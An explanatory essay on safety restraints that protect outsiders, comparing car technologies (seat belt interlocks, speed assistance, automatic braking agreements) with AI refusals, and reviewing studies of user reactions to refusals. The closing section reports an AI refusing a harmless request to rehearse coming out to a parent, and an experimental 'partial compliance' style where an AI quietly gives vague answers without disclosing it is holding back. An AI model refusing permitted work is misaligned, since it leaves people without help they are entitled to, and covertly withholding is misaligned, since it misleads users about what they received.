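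More than 60% of drivers find an audible speed warning acceptable in theory, but only 14% of those who have one use it. The comparison isn't exact, because the sound was optional and some owners may have left it off only because they never found it in the menu. The observers also deliberately included many Mazdas and Volvos. But automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the cars where drivers could turn it off, so general indifference to safety settings doesn't fully explain the low figure for speed sounds. Automatic braking activates only when a crash is close, while a speed warning can sound several times on the way to work.

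Which?, a British consumer group, surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025. Of those with speed assistance, 46% switched it off at least some of the time, more than for any other safety system it asked about. Most said they didn't need it. One driver told the group that her Hyundai had misread a 30 mph limit as 80. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of the more than 500 lorry drivers surveyed turned off lane-keeping assistance. Intelligent speed assistance was the second most commonly switched off.

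Better figures should exist, because the Commission's rules require carmakers to report how much of the time drivers have ISA on and how often they override it, separately for each type of warning. National authorities have had to send the totals to the Commission every six months since July 2024. These figures would help show whether more drivers use a system that turns back on at every start than one that remembers their last setting.

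When drivers switch off speed warnings, other people get less protection. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of audible warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. If only 14% of drivers used them and the benefit shrank in proportion, the cut would be 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7%. It could be even smaller, because the drivers who keep the sound on are probably not the ones who speed most. In the IIHS survey, frequent speeders were 20% less likely to accept ISA, though they were about as likely as others to say they would leave it on.

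Regulators and testers are now looking for a restraint that works and that drivers will accept. IIHS's draft *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), which aims to "balance effectiveness and consumer acceptance", looks at the system's settings when the driver starts the car, among other things. The EU may go further. *L’Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026), from the French magazine Caradisiac, says the Commission is working on a law that would require cars to slow themselves down by 2030. The magazine considers the idea dangerous, and the Commission hasn't confirmed the plan.

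### Restraints for drunk drivers and repeat speeders

An alcohol interlock won't let a car start until the driver blows into a tube and the device detects little or no alcohol. It usually requires more tests during the drive, so that a sober friend can't start the car for him. The device is at least as intrusive as the 1974 interlock. Courts and licensing authorities in many countries have been ordering it for convicted drunk drivers for decades, and this has provoked nothing like the revolt of 1974.

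Convicted drunk drivers generally reoffend less while an ignition interlock is in their car, but much of the improvement disappears after it is removed. The device mostly blocks drunk driving rather than changing drivers' habits. It still does a lot to protect the people they might have hit, but that protection depends on how long the order lasts. Some offenders avoid the device by saying they have no car or by driving someone else's.

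The EU has made alcohol interlocks easier to install without requiring them in every car. FERSI (2022), a group of European road safety research institutes, lists "alcohol interlock installation facilitation" among the requirements for new vehicles. Carmakers must design the car so that a mechanic can add the device if necessary, a provision most owners will never know about.

Some American lawmakers have applied the idea to speeding. Washington, DC, Virginia and Washington State have passed laws that require certain dangerous drivers to have a speed limiter, or let them have one instead of losing their licence. Virginia's law was due to take effect in July 2026 and Washington State's in 2029, so it is too early to know how these laws affect crashes. Drivers are often better off with a limiter than without a licence, because they can still drive to work.

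### Restraints that the boss chooses

Many companies have long fitted their lorries with governors, which hold them below one fixed speed, such as 65 mph. A governor prevents very fast driving on motorways but doesn't enforce a 30 mph limit on a street. Active ISA, the kind that limits the throttle, adjusts to each road's speed limit. Most systems also let the company allow drivers a margin above the limit, according to IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026).

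Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues studied 13 American fleets in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (2026). The fleets' managers said they used intelligent speed assistance (ISA) mainly to improve safety, including that of other road users, and to save money. Fewer speeding violations mean fewer fines, and better safety scores can lower insurance costs. Fleets with active ISA reported less speeding, and in IIHS's *ISA best practices* (2026) some managers also report less hard braking and vehicle wear. One fleet estimated that preventable collisions had fallen by 30%.

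These accounts come from managers who chose the systems, and managers whose trials failed may have said little about them. The 30% is one company's own estimate. The fleets do show that some companies will pay for a restraint without a law requiring it. The company buys the limiter and pays the fines and insurance premiums, while the person restrained is an employee who doesn't own the van. He may dislike the limiter as much as the drivers of 1974 disliked the interlock, but he could lose his job for disconnecting it. The owner of the boiler firm is in a similar position to these managers if her salesmen want an AI assistant that will lie for them.

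### The "kill switch"

In 2021 Congress again tried to put a restraint in every new car, telling NHTSA to require technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must be passive, so the driver doesn't have to blow into anything. It might use a camera that tracks his eyes or sensors that detect alcohol in the air around him. NHTSA was supposed to issue a rule by November 2024, after which carmakers would have two to three years to comply. It asked for comments early in 2024 but missed the deadline.

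Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Motor1's *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car* reports one mechanic's claim that the government will be able to shut off a car if the driver is impaired. By July 2026 such posts were common enough for Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, to correct them. The campaign had reached Congress by November 2023, when the House of Representatives narrowly rejected an attempt to block money for the rule.

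The law doesn't authorize officials to switch off cars remotely. The 2027 date probably comes from adding the three years allowed to carmakers to NHTSA's original deadline. Carmakers get at least two years after a final rule, so even a rule issued in December 2026 couldn't apply before December 2028. But the campaign is partly right. Under this law, a car might prevent its owner from driving because its software has assessed them as unfit, even though no court or employer imposed the restriction.

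Mistakes would be a serious problem even with very good technology, because most drivers are sober. Suppose, using invented figures, that one trip in 500 has a drunk driver, and that the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000. In a million trips, it would stop 1,900 of the 2,000 drunk drivers and 998 of the 998,000 sober ones, so about a third of the people it stopped would be sober. Someone who never drinks and makes two trips a day would be wrongly stopped roughly once every 500 days, and would probably complain to his congressman if it left him stranded outside a hospital.

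### Which restraints lasted?

| Restraint | Whom it restrains | Errors | Can the driver override it? | Who chose it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 belt interlock | Everyone with a new car | 19% of drivers reported a malfunction | Not legitimately, but easy to disable | Regulator | Congress banned the requirement after 14 months |
| ISA in the EU | Everyone with a new car | In three cars, wrong at about 10 to 26% of limit changes | Yes, and can switch it off each trip | EU | Still required |
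| Active ISA in fleets | Employees | No figure | Only as far as the company allows | Employer | Some companies keep buying it |
| Alcohol interlock | Mostly convicted drivers | No figure | No | Court or licensing authority | In use for decades |
| Impaired-driver detection | Everyone with a new car | Unknown | Undecided | Congress | No requirement in force by July 2026 |

Mandates that applied to all drivers survived when drivers could override them, as with ISA. Restraints without an easy override survived when they applied to convicted drivers or employees. The seat belt interlock failed; it applied to all drivers and gave them no legitimate way to override it. Impaired-driver detection could also apply to all drivers without a legitimate override, depending on how NHTSA writes the rule.

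The pattern rests on very few cases, and the interlock had other problems. A reliable version with comfortable belts might have survived, especially if it had come after people were used to buckling up. Drivers also tolerate some strict restraints that apply to everyone. An automatic car won't shift out of park unless the driver presses the brake, and Volvo has limited its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph) since 2020. Neither has drawn much complaint, because hardly anyone wants to do what they prevent. How often a restraint interferes with what drivers want to do may matter more than whether they can override it.

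But an override gives strangers the least protection from the drivers who use it most. The EU accepted this weakness to get a mandate that might last, and the interlock's history makes that decision look sensible. Allowing overrides makes less sense where a single one could do enormous harm. If any user could easily override an AI system's refusal to help make a biological weapon, the refusal would be useless as a safeguard.

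These cases are weak evidence of how much restraint drivers will accept purely to protect other people. Belts protect mainly the people wearing them. Speeding and drunk driving endanger strangers, but they also kill drivers, and a driver who leaves his speed warning on may be doing so to protect his licence. The interlock's failure is stronger evidence, because drivers rejected it even though it could have saved their own lives.

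## What did industry agreements and mandates add?

A carmaker deciding whether to add a feature that protects strangers is in much the same position as the man in the table. If it adds the feature alone, its cars cost more than its rivals' and most buyers see no benefit for the extra money. No rival can undercut it by leaving the feature out if every company adds it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company sells a million cars a year at $30,000 and the feature costs $50. If it raises its price by $50 while its rivals don't, it might lose 5,000 sales, mostly to those rivals. If they all raise their prices by $50, it loses only the customers who put off buying a new car, perhaps 1,700. So a company willing to fit the feature has a reason to want its rivals bound to do the same, by an agreement or by law. It may prefer an agreement because it can help write the terms. But an agreement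 does little good if a large competitor stays out and keeps its prices down.

American carmakers have made two agreements that nearly the whole industry joined, one to make large vehicles less dangerous to cars and one to fit automatic braking.

### Lowering the beams on SUVs and pickups

Cars have metal structures behind the front bumper that crumple in a crash and absorb its energy. These structures used to sit higher in SUVs and pickups, so an SUV or pickup that hit a car could miss the car's structures and ride up over its bonnet.

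Automotive Fleet reports that NHTSA asked carmakers to deal with the problem as more Americans bought large vehicles. Two trade associations and IIHS then led a series of meetings in 2003. Fifteen companies, representing virtually all the cars sold in the United States, signed the resulting agreement, according to HeraldNet's *Automakers will make future SUVs less lethal*.

*Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell, 2012) describes two ways a truck could meet the agreement's terms. A car's bumper zone is the strip between 16 and 20 inches from the ground. A manufacturer could lower a truck's main energy-absorbing structure until at least half of it overlapped at least half of that zone. Or it could leave the main structure where it was and attach a second one beneath it, sometimes called a blocker beam, that reached down to 16 inches or lower.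 The companies, which had helped write the rules, certified their own vehicles and could exempt any that they decided couldn't comply without becoming much less practical.

The second half of the agreement required better head protection in side crashes. Carmakers provided it mostly with side airbags, which protect the people who buy the car. A company could therefore advertise part of what it had promised, even if no customer asked about beam height.

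The deadline was September 2009, and The Auto Channel (2009) reported that every participating company would meet it for all the vehicles the agreement covered. Greenwell confirms that all light trucks of the 2010 model year were certified. But many had met the terms long before. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Effort To Make SUVs, Pickups Less Deadly To Car Occupants In Crashes* reports that 54% of 2004 SUVs and pickups had compliant fronts, as did 81% of 2007 models. Carmakers must have designed most of the 2004 models before signing the agreement, so it can account for less than half of the eventual total.

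### Did fewer people die in the cars they hit?

The early evidence was encouraging. Baker, Nolan and colleagues (2008), in *Crash compatibility between cars and light trucks*, compared trucks from the 2000 to 2003 model years that already met the terms with trucks that didn't. Belted car drivers were 19% less likely to die in head-on crashes with compliant trucks, and car drivers were 19% less likely to die when a compliant truck hit the driver's side of the car. However, the two groups contained different models, which could differ in other ways.

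Greenwell, who worked for NHTSA, dealt with this by comparing each model with itself. He counted deaths in cars hit by trucks from the last three model years before certification and the first three after, over the same calendar years. Deaths per million registered trucks fell from 48.7 to 44.8 a year, or by 8%. The rate fell by 17% for SUVs and rose by 5% for pickups, though the rise could easily be chance.

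Greenwell couldn't explain the difference. He wondered whether car-like SUVs accounted for the good result, but SUVs built on the same kind of frame as a pickup also improved, by 18%. Only 34 of the 57 models had a lower death rate after certification, which isn't significantly more than the half expected by chance. The results were better in the crashes where lower beams should matter most, when the front of a truck hits the side of a car. Deaths in those crashes fell by 13% overall and 24% for SUVs, but still not for pickups. He concluded that the evidence was "not sufficiently strong" to say definitely that the agreement had worked.

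The change is much larger over a longer period. FenderBender's *SUVs, pickups posing less safety risk to other drivers in crashes* reports that deaths in cars and minivans hit by SUVs fell from 44 per million registered SUVs in 2000–01 to 16 in 2008–09. According to IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), people in cars were 90% more likely to die in crashes with SUVs over 5,000 pounds than in crashes with other cars in 2011–16, and 20% more likely in 2017–22. IIHS attributes much of the improvement to the redesigned fronts, along with stronger cars and side airbags. But IIHS helped broker the agreement, so it isn't neutral, and these comparisons can't separate the beams' effect from that of other improvements.

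In 2017–22, pickups were still almost twice as deadly to people in cars as other cars were. Weight seems to be the main reason. In IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* (2019), pickups weighing 3,500 to 4,000 pounds killed car drivers at a rate only 23% higher than cars of the same weight did. The agreement did nothing about weight, and buyers may well notice a smaller pickup, though they won't notice a lower beam.

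### Twenty companies promise automatic braking

AEB was easier to agree on because it keeps the driver from hitting the car ahead. It also protects the people in that car, who are outsiders.

Twenty carmakers, which together accounted for more than 99% of US car sales, promised to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to at least 95% of their vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds by the production year that began in September 2022. Heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds, had until the production year that began in September 2025. Ten of the carmakers announced their commitment in September 2015 and the other ten joined in March 2016, according to NHTSA, which brokered the agreement with IIHS.

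The technical standard was low. IIHS tested the systems at 12 and 25 mph, and a car passed if it slowed by at least 10 mph before impact in one test, or by 5 mph in both. A car travelling at 25 mph could therefore pass even if it hit the one in front at 15 mph.

PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) shows how quickly AEB spread. PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. The figures come from nine companies with about 80% of the market, and the table gives the percentage of new vehicles with each feature. The agreement covered only ordinary AEB, which reacts to other vehicles.

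| Model year | AEB | AEB for pedestrians | Blind-spot warning | Lane-departure warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 25.1 | 12.6 |
| 2016 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 31.8 | 16.2 |
| 2017 | 25.3 | 19.0 | 38.2 | 32.6 |
| 2018 | 39.0 | 30.2 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| 2019 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| 2020 | 71.4 | 63.9 | 60.7 | 73.0 |
| 2021 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 66.2 | 79.4 |
| 2022 | 85.0 | 81.2 | 68.1 | 84.2 |
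| 2023 (to July) | 94.0 | 91.9 | 73.3 | 92.5 |

In 2015, six times as many new cars had blind-spot warning as had AEB. By 2019 AEB had overtaken it, but the agreement may not be the reason. Lane-departure warning spread about as fast as AEB and, like blind-spot warning, wasn't in the agreement. AEB and lane-departure warning both usually rely on a camera behind the windscreen, while blind-spot warning needs separate sensors at the back. Perhaps the agreement led carmakers to fit cameras, which they then also used for lane-departure warning. Or perhaps cameras were becoming cheap enough that carmakers would have fitted both systems anyway.

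The records of individual companies are more helpful. Toyota fitted AEB to 56% of its vehicles in 2017 and 90% in 2018, four years before the deadline year began, so it probably needed little pushing. Others waited. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Stellantis, which makes Jeeps and Ram pickups, went from 43% to 96% in a single year. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) gives the figures for the last companies to finish:

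| Company | 2022 | 2023 (deadline year) |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 73% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 75% | 99% |
| Maserati | 71% | 96% |
| Porsche | 70% | 96% |

These four companies were evidently working to the deadline, even though it had no legal force. Buyers of Chevrolets and Maseratis are unlikely to have all started demanding AEB in the same twelve months. The companies had to report publicly each year what share of their vehicles had AEB, and Consumer Reports criticised the slowest by name.

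When the companies signed, NHTSA estimated that the agreement would make AEB standard three years sooner than regulation could. The American rule that followed doesn't apply until 2029 at the earliest, so the agreement was at least six years faster. That comparison overstates the agreement's advantage, because the rule requires much better braking. The agreement may also have made a rule seem less urgent.

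IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026) announced that the industry had met the target for heavier vehicles too. Each company had committed to putting AEB on 95% of all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, with no separate target for the heaviest, so a company that sold enough small cars could leave its biggest pickups without AEB. In 2023 General Motors had already met the combined target with AEB on just 6% of its vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. These are the vehicles most dangerous to everyone else, and IIHS still advises people buying one to check whether it has AEB.

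### How many crashes did AEB prevent?

PARTS combined its vehicle data with police reports from 16 states. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) compared how often cars with and without AEB ran into the vehicle ahead. It used other kinds of crashes, which AEB shouldn't affect, to account for how much each group was driven.

Cars with AEB had 49% fewer of these crashes, and 55% fewer that caused a moderate or worse injury. The reduction for deaths and serious injuries was smaller, at 42%, perhaps because the worst crashes often involve speeds that AEB can't handle. Newer systems did better than older ones. The researchers knew only whether a car had AEB when it left the factory, not whether the driver had switched it off, so the reductions from a working system may be slightly larger.

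For pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the effect was much smaller. Cars that could brake for them had 8.5% fewer crashes that injured them, with a margin of error from 3.6% to 13.2%. An earlier study, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), reported 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. PARTS counted cyclists as well as pedestrians and had far more data, but that may not explain the whole difference, and the true figure for pedestrians is uncertain.

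### Pedestrians got a feature nobody had promised them

The 2016 agreement required nothing for pedestrians, but the share of new vehicles with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) still rose from 1.4% to 91.9% in eight years. That was almost exactly the same pace as for the version of AEB that protects the buyer.

Bundling is the most likely reason. To brake for the car ahead, a vehicle needs forward-facing sensors, a computer that interprets their data, and a way to apply the brakes. Once a manufacturer has paid for these, it mostly needs better software to recognise pedestrians, although some cars also need better sensors. None of the cars in the PARTS data had pedestrian AEB without ordinary AEB. The share of cars with AEB that could also brake for pedestrians rose from a third in 2015 to more than three-quarters in 2018 and 98% in 2023.

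Ratings also helped. IIHS introduced a pedestrian AEB test in 2019 and made it part of its safety awards. But nearly half of 2019 models already had the feature, so the test can't have started the trend. Soft bonnets never had that head start, because they do nothing for the driver.

Bundling put pedestrian automatic emergency braking in cars, but it didn't ensure that the system worked where pedestrians needed it. The 2022 IIHS study found no difference in pedestrian crashes between cars with and without it at night on roads without streetlights. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). Safe Home Alabama's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* reports that the study also found no evidence of a benefit where the speed limit was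 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

We might expect this from equipment that carmakers chose mainly to detect other cars. At night, a car is easier to detect than a pedestrian in a dark coat because it has tail lights and a metal body that reflects radar well.

Some manufacturers had solved the problem by then, but most hadn't had a reason to. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles tested for pedestrian AEB in the dark earned the top rating, while more than half got a basic score or no credit. The four included a Toyota Camry, so good night braking wasn't confined to luxury cars.

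### The American rule, and its moving deadline

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make AEB compulsory. The rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 goes far beyond the agreement:

| | 2016 agreement | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Lose 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Nothing | Avoid them in daylight and darkness |
| Top speed at which the system must still brake | Not specified | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
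| Deadline | 2023 for most vehicles | 1 September 2029 |

NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automatic Emergency Braking Will be Required by 2029* (2024).

Avoiding a crash at 62 mph is much harder than softening one at 25 mph. Under hard braking on a dry road, a car needs roughly 7 metres to stop from 25 mph and 43 metres from 62 mph. The system therefore has to recognise an obstacle from much further away, when it looks smaller and may turn out not to be in the car's path. Braking for something that isn't there may cause a rear-end crash.

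Several petitioners asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 the agency made small changes, such as correcting an error in one of the pedestrian tests, and refused the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The dispute then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the challenge was filed three days before the Trump administration took office and froze new regulations. In February 2025 the government asked the court to put the case on hold while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed. The court hasn't ruled on whether the requirements are lawful.

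On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. The legal deadline is still 2029 and the public has 60 days to comment, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, 2025 models had struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often systems brake for no reason.

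Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and police organisations, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that manufacturers still have nearly three years to comply. It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking, while delaying this rule.

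The 90% figure isn't a good argument, since a car can have AEB and still fail the rule's tests by a wide margin. NHTSA's reasoning also has a weakness. Under the 2016 agreement, four companies did a quarter of the work in the final year. If manufacturers tend to work to deadlines, slow progress three years before one is normal, and they may just adjust their pace to a new deadline.

NHTSA estimates the benefit at 360 lives saved a year, so a two-year delay would eventually mean about 720 more deaths if every company waits for the deadline. Some won't wait, so the actual number would be lower.

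The one-year delay to NHTSA's pedestrian crash rating also postponed its rating for pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) says that European law made AEB standard in 2022, seven years before the current American deadline. The EU put AEB in the same package as speed assistance and drowsiness warnings, so a feature that drivers like arrived with others that many switch off. NHTSA's 2023 proposal covered only AEB, and cycling groups complained that it didn't require cars to detect cyclists. The earlier European date doesn't necessarily mean better braking, and the American rule has demanding requirements for braking at speed and in the dark.

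### Would insurers or courts do the job instead?

If a car injures fewer people, its owner's insurer pays out less and could pass some of the saving on to the owner. PARTS cites studies of insurance claims in which some driver-assistance systems reduced the number of claims for injuries to other people by up to 24%. Most of this large saving comes from protecting people outside the car.

Suppose, using invented figures, that $200 of a driver's yearly premium pays for injuries to other people. If the best of these systems cuts those costs by 24% and the insurer passes on the full saving, the driver saves $48 a year. Over a few years, that would pay for a fairly expensive feature.

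The same calculation gives a much smaller saving for a soft bonnet. If pedestrians account for 5% of those injury costs, and a better bonnet cuts that portion by 16%, in line with the German evidence on serious injuries, the saving is $200 × 0.05 × 0.16 = $1.60 a year. The man in the table needed another $30 to be persuaded, so he would have to keep the car for nearly 19 years to save that much. An insurance discount can encourage buyers to choose a feature that prevents common and expensive claims, but it is too small to persuade them to choose one that makes a rare injury less severe.

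Even a worthwhile saving may not influence which car people buy. USAA advertised its $300 offer for airbags in 1988, but an insurer can also charge a little less for a model with a good record, and few buyers would know why. Insurers have probably done more for outsiders through IIHS, which helped broker both agreements and whose tests carmakers try hard to pass.

Liability has similar limits. A careless driver who hits a pedestrian has to compensate him, but the insurer usually pays, so the driver's incentive to buy a safer bonnet shrinks to something like the $1.60. If the pedestrian stepped out without looking, the driver may owe nothing. The pedestrian could sue the manufacturer instead, but he would have to persuade a court that a bonnet like most others on the road was defective. Automatic braking could even increase a manufacturer's legal risk, since the manufacturer is easy to blame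 when a car brakes for no reason and causes a crash. Nobody seems to have measured how much fear of such lawsuits has changed the way carmakers treat people outside the car.

### The levers side by side

| Lever | Feature | Years taken | Adoption reached | Evidence that the lever was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary demand | Blind-spot warning | 8 (2015–2023) | From 25% to 73% of new US vehicles | Moderate: no agreement or mandate covered it |
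| Separate rating | Pedestrian protection in Europe | 12 (1997–2009) | About a quarter of cars tested in 2008 had three of four stars | Moderate: scores rose, but slowly |
| Merged rating | Pedestrian protection in Australasia | 6 (2011–2017) | Average score rose from 18 to 25 out of 36 | Moderate: foreign laws explain part of the rise |
| Fleet purchasing | Pedestrian protection, through five-star rules such as BHP's | From 2012 | No figure | Weak |
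| Agreement | Lower front structures on SUVs and pickups | 6 (2003–2009) | All 2010 models, apart from exemptions | Moderate for adoption, weak for lives saved |
| Agreement | AEB | 7 (2016–2023) | At least 95% at each of 20 companies | Strong for the slowest companies, weak for the fastest |
| Agreement, through bundling | AEB for pedestrians | 8 (2015–2023) | From 1% to 92% of new US vehicles | Moderate: cheaper cameras and ratings also helped |
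| Mandate | Stability control | 4 (2007–2011) | All new US light vehicles | Strong for the last cars to get it |
| Mandate | AEB that avoids pedestrians in the dark | At least 5 (2024–2029) | Not yet in force | None yet |

The agreements look effective partly because of what carmakers chose to put in them. Buyers already want automatic emergency braking to some extent, and carmakers might have taken much longer to stop fitting hard bonnets under an agreement than under a law. The 2003 agreement is the best evidence that rivals will bind themselves to protect people who aren't their customers, but it only required them to lower a beam by a few inches or bolt another one underneath.

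## How do individual users respond when AI holds back for someone else's sake?

Users penalize AI that protects other people when they compare single answers, but their spending suggests that refusals seldom determine which AI they use. We might expect refusals to matter more. People who bought SUVs never noticed the lower beams that carmakers had agreed on, whereas a user notices a refusal at once and may be able to get the same thing from a rival a minute later.

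### What people ask for in advance

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when an earlier survey asked them to imagine telling an AI how to behave. Respondents wrote two to five sentences in their own words, so the answers show what came to mind first.

About half (49%) asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else. Another 21% wanted the AI to keep people from danger, and only 5% asked for obedience. The 21% includes both people who were thinking of outsiders, such as the one who wrote "Don't help terrorists", and people who wanted warnings or age limits to protect users.

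Guardrails, meaning limits on what an AI will say or do, came up in 162 answers, or 11%. Of these, 106 were in favor, 38 were opposed and 18 were mixed. Opponents often called guardrails censorship. Some people wanted to be able to override them after a warning, as European drivers can with speed assistance. In one case, the AI protected nobody when it refused to help a respondent rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

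Supporters of guardrails outnumbered opponents by nearly three to one, but almost nine in ten respondents didn't mention guardrails. The survey asked for principles that an AI should always follow, so people were answering more about how AI should behave in general than about what they would buy.

### Reporting the user to the police

An AI company can go further than refusing and report its user. Seven months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the suspect but didn't tell the police, because the account didn't meet its threshold of "credible and imminent planning" of serious violence.

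In a poll of 4,005 Canadians the next month, 45% said the law should make companies like OpenAI report users who discuss illegal activity, and another 32% said it should require reports even if the activity is only potentially illegal (Angus Reid Institute, *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Only 9% said the law should not require reporting. Among women aged 55 and over, 46% wanted even potentially illegal activity reported, compared with 17% of men under 35.

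Support was probably higher than usual so soon after a shooting. The question was also about a law for everyone, so we can't infer from it whether people would choose an AI that might report them. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A company can find illegal conversations only by monitoring legal ones too, but someone who considers these conversations sensitive can still support a reporting law by assuming it would affect only other people.

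*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) doubts that "whistleblowing" is the right word for an AI that reports its user, because the AI's duty to stay silent comes from the user's right to privacy. The paper also considers an AI that alerts users when its maker leaks or misuses their data. Users have an obvious reason to want such alerts, though the AI's maker may not.

People can also approve of an AI that they wouldn't use. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults about chatbots and robots that, for example, notice when an elderly parent has fallen or tell a hospital team that a patient is distressed. Respondents were far more likely to be glad that these existed for others than to seek them out for themselves. This looks like the gap in the self-driving car surveys, but it is weak evidence about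 restraint because the question concerned other people "who wanted to use it", and some respondents may not have had an elderly parent to worry about.

### Refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used records from Chatbot Arena to study how people react to real refusals. Visitors to this website type a request, get answers from two unnamed AI models, and pick the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch kept only the 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor sent a single message, so that each verdict was about one pair of answers.

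To find the refusals among almost 100,000 answers, he then labelled 3,500 by hand and used them to train a small language model to label the rest. Its labels matched his on 88% of the answers held back for testing. The labels separate ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as lacking access to today's gold price. They also separate refusals from disclaimers, in which the AI states a concern or a limitation but attempts the task anyway.

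| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons with another model's response, half as often as technical refusals and less than a quarter as often as normal answers. When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical ones 13%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

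Visitors minded ethical refusals much more than technical ones, even though they went without an answer in both cases. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the system but take an ethical refusal as a judgement on their motives.

Ethical disclaimers did much better, lowering the chance of winning by only about 7 points after the same adjustments. An AI that voices a concern and then does the task is like the continuous seat-belt buzzer, which worked better than the interlock. But because the user already has the answer, a disclaimer protects an outsider only if the user takes notice of it.

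### Why some refusals lose by less

Pasch ran the refused requests through an OpenAI tool that flags content such as violent, hateful, sexual or illegal material. Ethical refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time and lost 43%. For unflagged requests, they won 7% and lost 55%. He attributes the difference to people accepting a refusal more readily when they can see the reason for it. A user may find the reason easier to guess after asking for help with a crime than after asking for help cheating in a video game.

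But when a request is plainly harmful, the rival model has probably refused it too, which makes a tie more likely. Ties were more common for flagged requests, at 45% against 38%. Pasch didn't adjust this comparison for what the rival did, so some of the improvement may come from rivals also refusing rather than from users being more understanding. Even for flagged requests, refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

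Wording also made a difference. Ethical refusals that were longer by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much answers vary, won 9 percentage points more often. Those that stuck more closely to the subject of the request, also by one standard deviation, won 1.6 points more often. Longer refusals may seem less dismissive because they often give a reason or suggest an alternative. However, Arena visitors preferred longer answers of every kind, by about 8 points per standard deviation, so most of the advantage of longer refusals may have nothing to do with refusing well.

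An experiment gives better evidence on wording, because the researchers control what the AI says. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them a series of requests with invented motives. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for material to offend people. The AI either complied fully or held back in one of four ways:

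- It refused flatly.
- It refused and gave its reasons.
- It declined but offered related, safer information.
- It gave a vague, general answer without saying that it was holding anything back, which the researchers call partial compliance.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and flat refusals least. Giving reasons for a refusal helped somewhat, and partial compliance put them off less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

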